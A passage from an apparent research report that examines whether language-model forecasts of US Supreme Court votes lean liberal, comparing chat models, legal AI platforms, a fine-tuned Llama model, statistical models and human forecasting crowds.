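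This reasoning can't justify every excess of bloc forecasts. It applies only when the forecaster is unsure which side a unanimous Court would favor, but the Court's tendency to reverse is a fair indication of that side. If the forecaster is 60 percent sure of a unanimous reversal, for example, then it should predict a vote to reverse for each of the nine justices.

The wording of the question also matters. Asking a model for the single most likely line-up of the whole Court should produce too many unanimous forecasts, because unanimity is much more common than a 6–3 split. Isgur's model produced too few. If she asked it for line-ups rather than separate votes, the arithmetic above doesn't explain her result, and it becomes more likely that the model had a mistaken picture of the Court.

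A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by prompting the model for the probability that the justices will split into blocs in each case. If a quarter of a term's cases split that way and the model's answers average about 25 percent, it estimates the frequency of these splits accurately and its vote forecasts only look partisan. If the answers average 50 percent, the model overestimates how often the justices split.

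### What too many bloc forecasts do to direction

A bloc forecast assigns a conservative vote to every Republican appointee and a liberal vote to the three Democratic appointees. If a Republican appointee actually votes liberal, the forecast has made a conservative error, and it can make only liberal errors about the Democratic appointees. The table shows the errors a bloc forecast makes under different real results.

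| What the Court does | Conservative errors | Liberal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the liberal side | 6 | 0 |
| Unanimous for the conservative side | 0 | 3 |
| Splits into the two blocs, as forecast | 0 | 0 |
| Three Republican appointees join the three Democratic appointees | 3 | 0 |
| One Democratic appointee joins the six Republican appointees | 0 | 1 |

On the current Court, if a model wrongly predicts a split along ideological lines in equal numbers of unanimous liberal and unanimous conservative cases, it will make twice as many conservative errors as liberal ones in those cases. Forecasting too much division therefore tends to create a conservative lean, and is not itself a liberal one.

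The effect is large for the forecaster that always predicts blocs. Based on percentages from Epstein and colleagues, it would have made about 252 conservative errors and 92 liberal errors per 100 cases in October Term 2024 if all nine justices had voted in every case. Its conservative error rate would have been about 55 percent and its liberal error rate about 21 percent. This forecaster has no political preference, since it follows the same rule every time.

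For the same forecaster to lean liberal, unanimous conservative decisions would have to be far more common than unanimous liberal ones. Let *a* be the number of unanimous liberal decisions, *b* the number of unanimous conservative ones and *d* the number of bloc splits, and leave out every other kind of result. The two error rates are then

conservative error rate = 6a / (9a + 3d)

liberal error rate = 3b / (9b + 6d)

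The liberal rate is higher only if *b* is more than four times *a*. The ratio was far lower in October Term 2024. Slightly more than half of the unanimous decisions were liberal, as calculated from the justices' liberal percentages and the 42 percent of decisions that were unanimous.

Real models don't always predict a bloc split, and the unanimous cases they get wrong may not be typical. If a model wrongly forecasts a bloc split in seven unanimous cases, five decided conservatively and two liberally, it makes 15 liberal errors and 12 conservative ones. Stillwell and Harrington's models had the most trouble with politically prominent cases that ended on technical grounds. Whether those errors were liberal or conservative depends on who won the cases, which their abstract doesn't include.

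Forecasting too many divided decisions can also hide a liberal lean. Isgur's figures imply that the model forecast a divided decision in at least 12 cases that were unanimous. If it forecast a split between the liberal and conservative blocs in all 12, and six of the actual decisions were liberal and six conservative, it made 36 conservative errors and 18 liberal ones in those cases. If it also wrongly forecast 18 liberal votes from Roberts and Barrett in other cases, its liberal and conservative errors would be equal in number. An analyst who looked only at the totals would conclude that the model had no lean, even though it greatly overestimated how liberal Roberts and Barrett are.

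The most informative error is a liberal vote wrongly forecast for a Republican appointee, because a forecast of a party-line split never produces one. If a model makes this error often, something other than forecasting too many party-line splits must be responsible. The model might forecast too many reversals of conservative rulings, be wrong about the justice, or be biased toward the way it would decide the case itself. Liberal votes wrongly forecast for Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson are much weaker evidence of a liberal lean, since a model that forecasts too many party-line splits will produce them anyway.

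### Three legal platforms and the *Chatrie* case

Trachtenberg, Qian and Warnberg (2026) note that predictions of how courts will rule inform litigation strategy, settlement decisions and clients' expectations, and they describe generative AI as an apparently powerful new tool for making them. The clearest published example is a test of three commercial products for lawyers on the same pending case.

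*Chatrie v. United States* began with a 2019 robbery in Virginia. Police obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to hand over location data for devices that had been near the scene, and the data led them to Okello Chatrie. He argued that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. The Fourth Circuit voted 14 to 1 to uphold the refusal to exclude the evidence.

On 17 June 2026, 12 days before the Supreme Court ruled, The National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) published forecasts from Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, Harvey, and LexisNexis Protégé. The experimenters gave each platform the petition for certiorari, each side's main brief, one volume of the case record, and the oral argument transcript. They ran the same prompt once on each platform and did not reveal which platform gave which forecast.

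All three correctly forecast that the Court would reverse. The justices held 6–3, in an opinion by Kagan, that the police had conducted a search when they obtained the location data (Defender Services Office, *SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment*, 2026). Alito wrote a dissent (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The Supreme Court Database codes votes for the accused in criminal procedure cases as liberal, which makes it possible to check whether the forecasts lean liberal or conservative. The vote totals alone give the net lean, because any excess of forecast over actual liberal votes equals the number of votes wrongly forecast as liberal minus the number wrongly forecast as conservative.

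| Forecast | Votes for Chatrie | Republican appointees forecast to vote for him | Liberal errors minus conservative errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 5 | Roberts, Gorsuch | −1 |
| Platform 2 | 5 | Roberts, Gorsuch | −1 |
| Platform 3 | 7 | Roberts, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh, Barrett | +1 |
| Bloc forecast, for comparison | 3 | None | −3 |
| Actual result | 6 | | |

Two platforms predicted one vote too few for Chatrie, and the third predicted one too many. None predicted a split by party bloc, although one might expect that forecast in a criminal procedure case. All three predicted that Gorsuch and Roberts would side with Chatrie, and their explanations for Gorsuch emphasized his view of property rights. Giving a model the full arguments and asking it to explain each justice's vote may make it rely less on party, but one case can't establish that, and Isgur's model had the briefs too.

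The correct forecast of reversal is a little more impressive than it first appears. Feldman recounts that after the oral argument, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to allow geofence warrants. The platforms had the transcript of that argument and still forecast the opposite. But the baseline of always predicting reversal would also have picked the right winner.

The platforms were less successful at predicting what the Court would decide, which a model can get wrong even when it predicts the winner and most of the votes correctly. Their combined answers pointed to a ruling that judges must supervise the later steps of the process, in which the police narrow the list of devices and ask for names. According to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), the Court decided that there had been a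 search but left it to the Fourth Circuit to determine whether the warrant was reasonable.

The prompt also makes it hard to tell whether a platform's own reading of the law influenced its vote forecasts. The experimenters told each platform that it was acting as the justices and deciding the case "based solely on the uploaded record". They then asked it to predict each justice's vote, with a justification based on that justice's interpretive approach. Most of what a model knows about Gorsuch's approach comes from outside the record, so it couldn't easily follow both instructions. They also asked for a majority opinion and a concurrence or dissent in the same prompt.

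The experimenters acknowledge most of these limits, noting that differences between the products, the wording of the prompt and the number of tasks could have affected the results, and that parts of the record were under seal. Publishing before the ruling is still a strength, because the products could not have drawn on the decision.

### SCOTUSbot and the Trump cases

The Economist has also used its tool to make public forecasts before rulings. In the version Smith describes, the newspaper gave the tool briefs and oral arguments and ran each case ten times, producing vote counts, explanations and mock opinions. Smith reports that the forecasts were often right or close, but the tool sometimes analyzed the wrong case. Its output became "unhinged" in one case where it had no oral argument.

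A later version creates a "digital twin" of each justice from the justice's votes, speeches and writings, according to The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump*. It falls somewhere between a general-purpose model and one trained on the Court's records. Good Judgment Open, a forecasting website, invited people to compete against the tool in its *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, which covered some of the most prominent cases of October Term 2025.

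In *Trump v. Cook*, which concerned whether the President could remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the tool predicted that he would lose by 7–2 or 6–3. He lost, but Wake Up To Politics' *Trump’s Three Biggest Miscalculations* lists only Roberts and Kavanaugh as joining the three Democratic appointees, a majority of five. The tool therefore forecast one or two too many votes against the President, and the extra votes were from Republican appointees, since all three Democratic appointees were already in the majority. If a vote against the President counts as liberal here, as it would under the newspaper rule of thumb, this is the informative kind of liberal error.

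SCOTUSbot also forecast that Trump would lose on birthright citizenship, as the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings* reported before the decision. In that case, *Trump v. Barbara*, Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett joined the three Democratic appointees against him. A forecast based only on the appointing president's party would have picked the wrong winner in both this case and *Cook*, so SCOTUSbot did not rely only on party in either.

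The tool was much further off on an earlier case, *Trump v. United States* (2024), which concerned presidential immunity. Smith writes that it was unequivocal that the case should have come out 7–2 or 9–0 against Trump. The Court had ruled in his favor, with the six Republican appointees in the majority. Scored as a forecast, the tool's answer would contain between four and six liberal errors, all on Republican appointees. But "should have come out" suggests the tool was judging the case rather than predicting the votes, and the ruling was already about a year old, so there was no outcome left to forecast. The answer may reveal more about how the model reads the law than about how it expects the justices to vote.

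All of these cases are prominent, and the President had a personal or political stake in each. If the tool consistently overestimated the votes against Trump in such cases, the cause might be specific to him, such as an assumption that justices will enforce limits on a President who departs from settled practice. Even a consistent pattern therefore wouldn't show that the tool leans liberal in disputes about pensions, patents or prison sentences.

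### Accuracy scores with no direction

Some of the best-known results give only overall accuracy, which doesn't show which side the errors favored. According to Stiglitz, *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?* (Haim et al., 2026) found that language models correctly forecast 76 to 82 percent of case outcomes for October Term 2023. Always predicting reversal would have been right 71.4 percent of the time on average since 2007. The models' advantage over that baseline is about five to ten percentage points, or three to six cases in a term of 60. The Court finished deciding the 2023 Term cases in the summer of 2024, so models trained on later data may have seen the outcomes.

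Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who argues before the Supreme Court, ran a similar test in June 2024, but it measured something different. Cowen (2024) quotes his description of the method in *Claude 3 for SCOTUS?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. Unikowsky downloaded the briefs in every merits case the Court had decided so far that term, gave them to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and asked some follow-up questions. According to the post, Claude reached the same result as the Court in 27 of 37 cases.

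Unikowsky asked Claude to decide the cases rather than predict the Court's rulings, so its agreement with the Court in 27 of 37 cases (73 percent) isn't directly comparable with the forecasting scores. He wrote that in the ten disagreements he often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's. He also noted that some of them had little to do with Claude, such as *DeVillier v. Texas*, where the Court sent the case back without deciding the question it had agreed to hear. As a forecasting score, 27 would be barely better than always predicting reversal, which would get about 26 of 37 cases right at the average reversal rate.

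Unikowsky had heard concerns that AI would be "woke" but found Claude "studiously moderate". He may be right, but this is one reader's impression of the opinions, and in the quoted passage he doesn't count how often Claude sided with the liberal party when the Court did not.

Josh Blackman founded FantasySCOTUS and helped build an early statistical algorithm for forecasting the Court's decisions. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito*, he writes that AI has "completely obliterated" that earlier work. He thinks an AI agent would now forecast far more accurately than his algorithm, but he provides no test results.

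### Which results allow a lean to be calculated

| Test | What is public | Can the lean be calculated? |
|---|---|---|
| Stillwell and Harrington | A summary of findings for four models on a full term | Not from the summary, but forecasts by justice would allow it |
| Haim and colleagues | Case-level accuracy, as Stiglitz reports it | No |
| Isgur | Shares of unanimous and 6–3 forecasts | No |
| Legal platforms on *Chatrie* | A forecast for every justice from each platform | Yes, but for one case |
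| SCOTUSbot on *Cook* | A range of vote counts | Only the net direction, for one case |
| Unikowsky's test | Number of agreements with the Court | No, and it isn't a forecast |

The four forecasts with a usable vote count come from only two cases. The three *Chatrie* forecasts have net scores of −1, −1 and +1, and the *Cook* forecast has +1 or +2. The total is 0 or +1, a surplus of at most one liberal error in 36 forecast votes.

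## Trained models and human forecasters as a comparison

Post-training, the tuning that turns a text-predicting program into a chat assistant, may affect how a model handles political questions. If post-training alone made forecasts lean liberal, forecasters that never went through it should not share the lean. These include people, statistical models and, with some reservations, language models trained on the justices' own votes or opinions. None of the main studies of these forecasters counts liberal and conservative errors, but some publish enough detail to work out part of the answer.

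### How the Experience Model works

The most detailed results come from the model that Stiglitz calls the Experience Model. It forecasts whether each justice will vote to affirm or reverse. He built and tested it in five steps:

1. He collected the lower-court ruling, the briefs and the oral argument transcript for about 1,000 decisions, starting with the 2010 term, when Kagan joined the Court.
2. He prompted leading language models to extract the details most likely to matter, such as the consequences of adopting one legal rule over another. The resulting case files also record how often each justice questioned each side, how hostile the questions were and who interrupted whom.
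3. He fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta lets anyone download, on the votes from the 2010 to 2023 terms. For each justice in each case, the model gave a probability of a vote to reverse, and the training procedure adjusted the model to bring that probability closer to the real vote.
4. He had the model forecast the 2024 term, which he had kept out of the training data. For each vote, it made several forecasts with parts of its network randomly switched off, and he used the average.
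5. To forecast the winner, he simulated each case 10,000 times from the nine probabilities, allowing for the justices' tendency to vote together, and counted how often the Court reversed.

The case files contain no press commentary, forecasts by other people or decision dates, so the model can't copy a reporter's prediction about a particular case. Llama had probably already learned from plenty of general writing about the Court, though.

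The Experience Model is an imperfect example of a forecaster without post-training. Stiglitz doesn't say whether he started from the base or assistant version of Llama, and the models that prepared the case files were presumably assistants. If they described liberal arguments more favorably, the files would carry that slant. Fine-tuning on real votes should remove much of its effect, because a model that predicted too many liberal votes would have done worse in training. A chat model that only answers a prompt gets no such correction. The assistants could also have leaked results into the files if their training data covered the 2024 term's rulings.

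### More votes wrong, more cases right

In October Term 2024, the Experience Model correctly forecast 74 percent of votes and 82 percent of case outcomes. The combined forecasts of FantasySCOTUS players were right about 80 percent of votes (81 percent in Stiglitz's table) and 76 percent of case outcomes.

This can happen because forecasting the winner takes only a majority of the votes. Suppose two forecasters predict ten unanimous cases:

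| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong votes | Three in every case | All nine in two cases |
| Correct votes, out of 90 | 60 (67%) | 72 (80%) |
| Correct winners, out of 10 | 10 | 8 |

Forecaster A makes more errors but spreads them out, so they never change the predicted winner. In a 5–4 case, however, one mispredicted vote can make the predicted winner wrong.

The Experience Model's tendency to forecast reversal probably helped too. The reversal baseline is more accurate on cases than on votes, so a forecaster that leans toward reversal also tends to do better on cases. Based on the published rates, the model forecast reversal in about 47 of the 56 cases, and the Court reversed in 41.

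The model predicted too many reversals when it had to pick a side, but the probabilities it gave for reversal were too low. They averaged about 65 percent, while the Court reversed in 73 percent of cases. Forecasts of liberal votes could show the same mismatch, so a researcher who finds a lean in yes-or-no answers should check whether it also appears in the probabilities. The model was still well calibrated by the usual scores, and it was right in every case where it was at least 75 percent confident.

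The model's advantage over the crowd is six percentage points, or only three or four cases. The crowd's accuracy can vary by more than six points between terms. It was 81 percent in the 2021 term, 75 percent in 2022 and 83 percent in 2023, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, Back-to-Back Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS*. The best prompted model in Haim and colleagues' test also predicted 82 percent of cases correctly, though in a different term, so it isn't clear that training on votes improves case forecasts.

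The crowd also had more information. FantasySCOTUS lets players change their forecasts until the Court releases its decision, so they can use commentary and notice how long a case is taking. The Experience Model has to make its forecast when oral argument ends.

### Errors by justice

Stiglitz reports the model's accuracy, precision and recall for each justice, the last two for votes to reverse. Precision is the share of forecast votes to reverse that were correct, and recall is the share of actual votes to reverse that the model forecast correctly. Together, the three figures are enough to reconstruct the number of errors of each type to within about a vote.

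| Justice | Correct forecasts (%) | Votes to affirm, forecast as reverse | Votes to reverse, forecast as affirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | 86 | 5 | 3 |
| Jackson | 86 | 3 | 5 |
| Roberts | 77 | 8 | 5 |
| Kavanaugh | 74 | 7 | 8 |
| Kagan | 71 | 8 | 8 |
| Barrett | 70 | 10 | 7 |
| Gorsuch | 70 | 14 | 2 |
| Thomas | 70 | 7 | 10 |
| Alito | 67 | 5 | 13 |

The errors differ most between Gorsuch and Alito. The model predicted far too many votes to reverse for Gorsuch and too few for Alito, so a general preference for reversal can't explain both. The table doesn't show whether either set of errors leaned liberal, because that depends on which side won in the lower court in each case, and the paper doesn't break the errors down that way.

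The model correctly predicted 81 percent of the Democratic appointees' votes and 71 percent of the Republican appointees'. A forecaster with a liberal lean would show a gap in this direction, because it gets more conservative votes wrong and Republican appointees cast more of those votes. If both groups voted liberal as often as they did in October Term 2024, the lopsided forecaster from the invented example would correctly predict about 80 percent of the Democratic appointees' votes and 76 percent of the Republican appointees'.

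The gap has other possible explanations. Stiglitz suggests that the liberal justices are easier to forecast because they are a minority with little control over which cases the Court takes, and many of the hard cases divide the conservatives. His example is *NRC v. Texas*, in which Kavanaugh wrote that a challenger had no right to judicial review of a nuclear regulator's decision, while Thomas and Alito dissented. The samples are also small. Forecast accuracy for Sotomayor differs from that for Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Gorsuch at about the usual threshold for statistical significance, but does not differ significantly from that for Kagan.

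The two wrong forecasts that Stiglitz discusses in detail err in opposite directions. In *Thompson v. United States*, the model forecast that Alito and Thomas would uphold a conviction for making false statements, but they voted for the defendant. Both errors are conservative under the Supreme Court Database's criminal procedure rule. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the model forecast that the same two justices would vote against a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages, but they voted to uphold it. Both errors are liberal if a vote for the party claiming free speech counts as liberal.

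Stiglitz suspects that the model relied too heavily on the justices' ideology in *Thompson* and, in *Paxton*, on their record of using the First Amendment against regulation. Neither explanation requires the model to have a political preference.

### Errors by issue and vote margin

The First Amendment cases are an exception, because their published figures allow a directional count. There were four cases and 36 votes, half of them to reverse. The model correctly predicted all 18 votes to reverse but also predicted reversal for nine of the 18 votes to affirm. Stiglitz's results table doesn't name the four cases, but the votes match *Paxton*, *TikTok v. Garland*, *Mahmoud v. Taylor* and *Catholic Charities Bureau v. Wisconsin*. In all four, the party claiming a First Amendment right had lost in the lower court, so a vote to reverse was a vote for that party.

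If such votes count as liberal, all nine errors were liberal. The liberal error rate was 50 percent and the conservative error rate was zero. Always forecasting reversal would have produced an even larger gap, with 18 liberal errors and no conservative ones, so these four cases can't distinguish a liberal lean from a tendency to predict reversal. The liberal label is also debatable, since the winners in *Mahmoud* were parents with religious objections to an LGBT-themed curriculum.

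Criminal procedure was the hardest area for the model, which got 69 percent of the votes and six of the ten cases right. It missed about 15 votes to reverse and 13 votes to affirm. These totals don't show whether the errors favored the defendant or the government, because either side may have won in the lower court.

The model did best on 6–3 decisions, with 86 percent of votes correct, and worst on 7–2 decisions, with 66 percent. The human crowd correctly predicted the winner in 89 percent of 6–3 cases but only 50 percent of 7–2 cases. The model got 90 percent of the cases decided in June right, compared with 67 percent of those decided in the previous three months. Many of the June cases were politically prominent. Splits along familiar ideological lines seem to be easy for both people and models to forecast.

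That doesn't show whether the Experience Model forecasts too many such splits, as Stillwell and Harrington found chat models do. It did forecast some dissents that never happened. It got about 52 votes wrong in the 23 unanimous cases, too many to have come only from cases where it also got the winner wrong. How often it forecast these false dissents is unclear because the paper's accuracy table implies that the model missed the winner in three unanimous cases, but a footnote lists five. If it missed three, at least 25 of the wrong votes were in cases where it picked the right winner. If it missed five, at least seven were.

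### When the model has less to go on

Stiglitz also trained a version of the model without the oral argument data. The justices' questions help forecasters because justices tend to be harder on the side they will vote against. *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (Dickinson, 2023) describes research showing that the more questions a judge asks one side, the more likely she is to vote against it. The judge may be testing an argument she finds weak, or trying to show her colleagues its weakness.

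| Result in October Term 2024 | With oral argument (%) | Without oral argument (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct votes | 74 | 70 |
| Correct cases | 82 | 71 |
| Votes to affirm that the model missed | 39 | 70 |
| Votes to reverse that the model missed | 19 | 9 |

Without oral argument, the model was slightly worse at predicting winners than the rule of always forecasting reversal, which was right 73 percent of the time. It missed about 121 votes to affirm and 30 votes to reverse, while the full model missed similar numbers of each. With less information about each case, the reduced model relied more on the Court's tendency to reverse.

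This shows how missing information can produce a lopsided error pattern. The training data, the underlying Llama model and the term were the same, and only the inputs and a small change in training length differed. A chat model given just a case name and a short summary might similarly default to reversal, a party-line vote or a liberal result, and each default would produce a different directional lean.

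Information from oral argument improved forecast accuracy by ten percentage points or more for Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, but made little difference for Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh. Without that information, the model predicted Gorsuch's votes correctly only about 55 percent of the time.

Kirill Muzyka, the FantasySCOTUS champion, told The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that oral argument matters in less ideological cases, where justices often arrive without firm views. Stiglitz's results by issue only partly fit this. Oral argument helped in criminal procedure and due process cases, but it also helped in First Amendment and union cases and did not help in economic cases.

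### Nine small models of nine justices

An earlier experiment comes closer to testing language models without post-training. In *Blind Judgement*, Hamilton (2023) used GPT-2, a small text-predicting model from 2019 that OpenAI never tuned as an assistant. He first trained it on the Court's unanimous cases from 2010 to 2016, then made nine copies and trained each on the opinions one justice had written. Each copy received the issue and a short description of the case, wrote an opinion and then voted for or against the party bringing the appeal. The majority vote decided the case.

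The system got 60 percent of its 96 test cases right. A single model trained on the Court's majority opinions got 54 percent, so separate models for each justice seem to have helped. But 60 percent is low for this Court, since Katz and colleagues found that always forecasting reversal would have been right in 64.6 percent of a larger set of cases from the 2011 to 2016 terms.

| Justice | Party of appointing president | Correct votes (%) |
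|---|---|---|
| Alito | Republican | 65 |
| Ginsburg | Democratic | 62 |
| Thomas | Republican | 59 |
| Breyer | Democratic | 58 |
| Roberts | Republican | 57 |
| Kagan | Democratic | 56 |
| Kennedy | Republican | 54 |
| Sotomayor | Democratic | 51 |
| Scalia | Republican | 50 |

Hamilton concluded that conservative justices are more predictable, but his table gives little support for this. The model's average accuracy is 57 percent for both Republican and Democratic appointees, and its accuracy is lowest for Scalia, one of the Court's best-known conservatives. Hamilton based his conclusion on a correlation of 0.56 between the model's accuracy for a justice and how often that justice voted against decisions that changed precedent. Opposing such changes isn't the same as being conservative, particularly when a conservative majority is making them. With only nine justices, a correlation at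 least this strong in either direction would appear by chance about one time in nine.

The system often invented the precedents in its opinions. Hamilton takes its better-than-chance accuracy as a sign that the Court's own decisions may not always rest on coherent legal reasoning. That inference seems too strong, since a model can learn how a justice tends to vote on certain topics without reproducing the justice's reasoning. He doesn't report which way the wrong votes leaned.

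### Statistical models and the crowd

Statistical models can't have political opinions, but their errors can still be lopsided. The best-known early test covered the 2002 term. As Stiglitz recounts, Ruger and colleagues (2004) gave a statistical model six facts about each case, including the appeals court it came from and whether the ruling below was liberal or conservative. The model correctly forecast 75 percent of the outcomes. Before oral argument, 83 law professors and appellate lawyers forecast cases in their own areas of expertise and were right 59 percent of the time. Combining the experts' forecasts in each case raised this to 66 percent. The model and the experts did about equally well on individual votes, forecasting 67 to 68 percent correctly.

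Katz and colleagues later reached 70.2 percent of cases and 71.9 percent of votes over almost two centuries. One of their inputs measures how far a justice's past votes are, on average, from the ideological direction of the lower court's ruling. Their model became weaker compared with the reversal baseline under Chief Justice Roberts. Stiglitz reran updated versions of both statistical models on October Term 2024, which allows a comparison on the same term:

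| Forecaster, October Term 2024 | Correct votes (%) | Correct cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Experience Model | 74 | 82 |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 80–81 | 76 |
| Katz and colleagues' model | 68 | 75 |
| Ruger and colleagues' model | 68 | 72 |
| Always reverse | 65 | 73 |

Any forecaster that learns from past votes can develop a liberal lean if the justices become more conservative, because it would keep predicting the old voting pattern. More of its errors would then be conservative votes forecast as liberal. The opposite would happen if the justices became more liberal. Stiglitz identifies such change over time as the most significant risk for his own model. A chat model that learned mostly from writing about an earlier Court could make the same mistake even if post-training contributed nothing.

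The crowd's most frequently cited score is a peak accuracy of 80.8 percent of cases, from Katz and colleagues' study of FantasySCOTUS. That was the best result from 277,201 ways of combining the players' forecasts, and the researchers could identify the winning method only after seeing the results. It used up to 22 of the most accurate players who had forecast at least five earlier cases, and gave the best of them more weight. Following the majority of players got 66.4 percent, barely better than the baseline of always forecasting reversal. Most of the other methods also beat that baseline, typically by almost ten percentage points.

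### Do people forecast the result they want?

People often expect their preferred candidate to win an election, so a liberal court-watcher might expect too many liberal votes. If human forecasters do this, a chat model that learned from their commentary could copy their liberal or conservative lean. But neither the FantasySCOTUS study nor Stiglitz's summary of the expert forecasts compares the forecasters' politics with their errors, so they can't show whether forecasters have this bias.

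Katz and colleagues do report accuracy for each justice, averaged over all their ways of combining the crowd. It was 75.0 percent for Alito, 74.7 for Kagan, 74.5 for Ginsburg, 74.0 for Scalia, 73.3 for Roberts, 73.0 for Thomas, 72.6 for Sotomayor, 72.3 for Breyer and 72.2 for Kennedy. The four Democratic appointees average 73.5 percent and the five Republican appointees also average 73.5. (This leaves out Gorsuch, who had only 14 votes in the sample.)

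The crowd therefore forecast both groups about equally well, unlike the Experience Model. This is weak evidence against a large liberal lean, which would tend to lower accuracy for the Republican appointees. It doesn't rule one out, because the crowd might have been better at forecasting those justices for other reasons. Individual players could also have had strong leans that canceled out in the crowd. Players earn points for each vote they predict correctly, which gives them a reason to predict the votes they expect rather than the ones they want.

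A researcher could answer much of this with the crowd's data. The study covers 545,845 final forecasts of individual votes, and its authors said they would release the data without players' identities. A researcher could match each forecast to the database's liberal or conservative labels and calculate both error rates, for the crowd and for its more active players. This would provide a human benchmark for chat models, which currently have none. Showing that players' wishes caused a lean would be harder, because a player can overestimate liberal votes without wanting them. Researchers would need to ask players about their politics, and following them over time would be difficult, since only 108 of the 7,284 took part in three or more terms.

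### Isolating post-training

If chat models leaned liberal and the Experience Model did not, researchers couldn't attribute the difference to post-training, because the models also differ in other ways. The Experience Model was trained on 14 terms of labeled votes, used prepared case files and output a probability of reversal instead of a written answer. A chat model may have only a short prompt, and its answer can depend on whether the question mentions politics.

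A better test would compare two versions of the same model. Meta released Llama 3.1 70B both as a base model and as an assistant. Researchers could give both versions identical case files from a term not covered by their training data and, without any fine-tuning, get a probability for each justice's vote. The base version might need a few worked examples to answer in the right format, so the assistant should get the same ones. If only the assistant overestimated liberal votes, post-training would be the likely cause. If both did so to the same extent, the error probably came from their pretraining text or from how the researchers presented the cases.

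## Models asked to decide the cases themselves

If a model's own preference affects its forecasts, that preference should also appear when the model decides cases itself. In published results, models' decisions look somewhat liberal, though less so than the same models' answers to survey questions about policy. These answers are not forecast errors, even when the model disagrees with the Court.

### Forty models on the justices' scale

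Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, ran the largest test of this kind, and have since extended it to cases and models from 2026. They collected 1,749 cases that the Court decided between 2006 and 2026. They told each of 40 models to pretend to be a Supreme Court judge ruling on the case, gave it a description, and let it answer only "Side A", "Side B" or "Neither". (The wording of the options varied a little between cases.)

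The researchers then combined the models' answers with the votes of the 16 justices who served during those years and estimated a position for everyone on a single line from liberal to conservative. The method, item response theory, lets political scientists compare justices who voted on different cases. In its standard form, the chance that voter i picks Side A in case j is

Φ(βⱼθᵢ − αⱼ)

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal curve. The voter's position on the line is θ. The value of α shows how hard it is for Side A to win votes in that case, and β shows how sharply the case divides voters by position. If β is 1.5 and α is 0, a voter at +1 picks Side A 93 percent of the time and a voter at −1 picks it 7 percent of the time. If β is near zero, as in a case where nearly everyone agrees, a voter's position makes almost no difference.

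The researchers specified only that Antonin Scalia belongs on the conservative side of the line and Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the liberal side, and inferred the rest from voting patterns, so nobody has to decide in advance which side of a case is liberal. This avoids the hindsight problem in the Supreme Court Database's labels. It also means that "liberal" here means voting like Ginsburg, which isn't quite the same as casting votes the database would label liberal.

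Every model in the published chart was to the left of Roberts and of Anthony Kennedy, who retired in 2018. GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, Nemotron 3 120B and GPT 5.4 Mini were closest to the center. Four models were further left than Jackson: Calme 3.3 3B, Phi 3.5 Mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B.

Aldahoul and colleagues also calculated how often each model voted the same way as each justice, and averaged the results separately for Democratic and Republican appointees. Most models agreed with the two groups at similar rates, so they looked balanced by this measure.

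### Why the two results are compatible

Rates of agreement hide differences because the justices often agree with each other. Suppose the Democratic and Republican appointees take the same side in 80 of 100 cases and opposite sides in the other 20. The table shows a hypothetical model that leans clearly liberal in the 20 cases where they split.

| | Cases | Model agrees with Democratic appointees | Model agrees with Republican appointees |
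|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups on the same side | 80 | 52 | 52 |
| Groups on opposite sides | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 66 | 58 |

This model's two rates of agreement differ by only eight percentage points, even though it sided with the Democratic appointees in 70 percent of the cases where the groups disagreed. Item response theory relies much more on those divided cases to separate the justices, so it would probably place the model on the liberal side.

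The real models seem to have been less one-sided than this. Aldahoul and colleagues coded each answer as +1 if it matched the side that most Republican appointees took and −1 if it matched the side that most Democratic appointees took. The models' scores had a median variance of 0.99, out of a maximum of 1. The variance equals 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers coded +1, so a model at 0.99 split its answers about 55 to 45. The researchers coded the justices by whether they voted with most of their own party's appointees. The justices' median variance was 0.30, which implies that they did so about 92 percent of the time.

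Aldahoul and colleagues argue that the models' votes scatter because the description of a case rarely makes clear which side is conservative. A model with scattered votes will tend to fall near the middle of the line, whatever its political leaning. Roberts and Kennedy are to the right of the middle, so even a model that voted at random would probably fall to their left.

That makes "left of Roberts and Kennedy" fairly weak evidence of a liberal preference. Random answering is a poorer explanation for the four models that landed to the left of Jackson. But all four are small, with at most eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and lawyers are unlikely to use models of that size to forecast cases.

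The scale oddly places Kavanaugh, Barrett and Gorsuch closer to the center than Kennedy, who often supplied the deciding vote for the liberal side. They served for less of the period, and the kind of model behind the scale tends to place voters with fewer recorded votes nearer the middle. A language model could be left of Roberts on this scale and still be about level with Gorsuch.

The language models also outnumber the justices in every case, so disagreements among the models help determine what the line measures. In 305 of the 1,749 cases, the models are the only voters because individual justices have no recorded votes. These are mostly unsigned orders, summary rulings and decisions about whether to hear a case. Only the other 1,444 cases can show whether a model agreed with a justice.

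The study covers 43 models, but only 40 answered the court cases and only 32 appear in the chart, which leaves out models that answered "Neither" in more than half of the cases. Those models might have leaned either way in the cases they did decide, so the statement that every model is left of Roberts and Kennedy applies only to models that chose a side in at least half of the cases.

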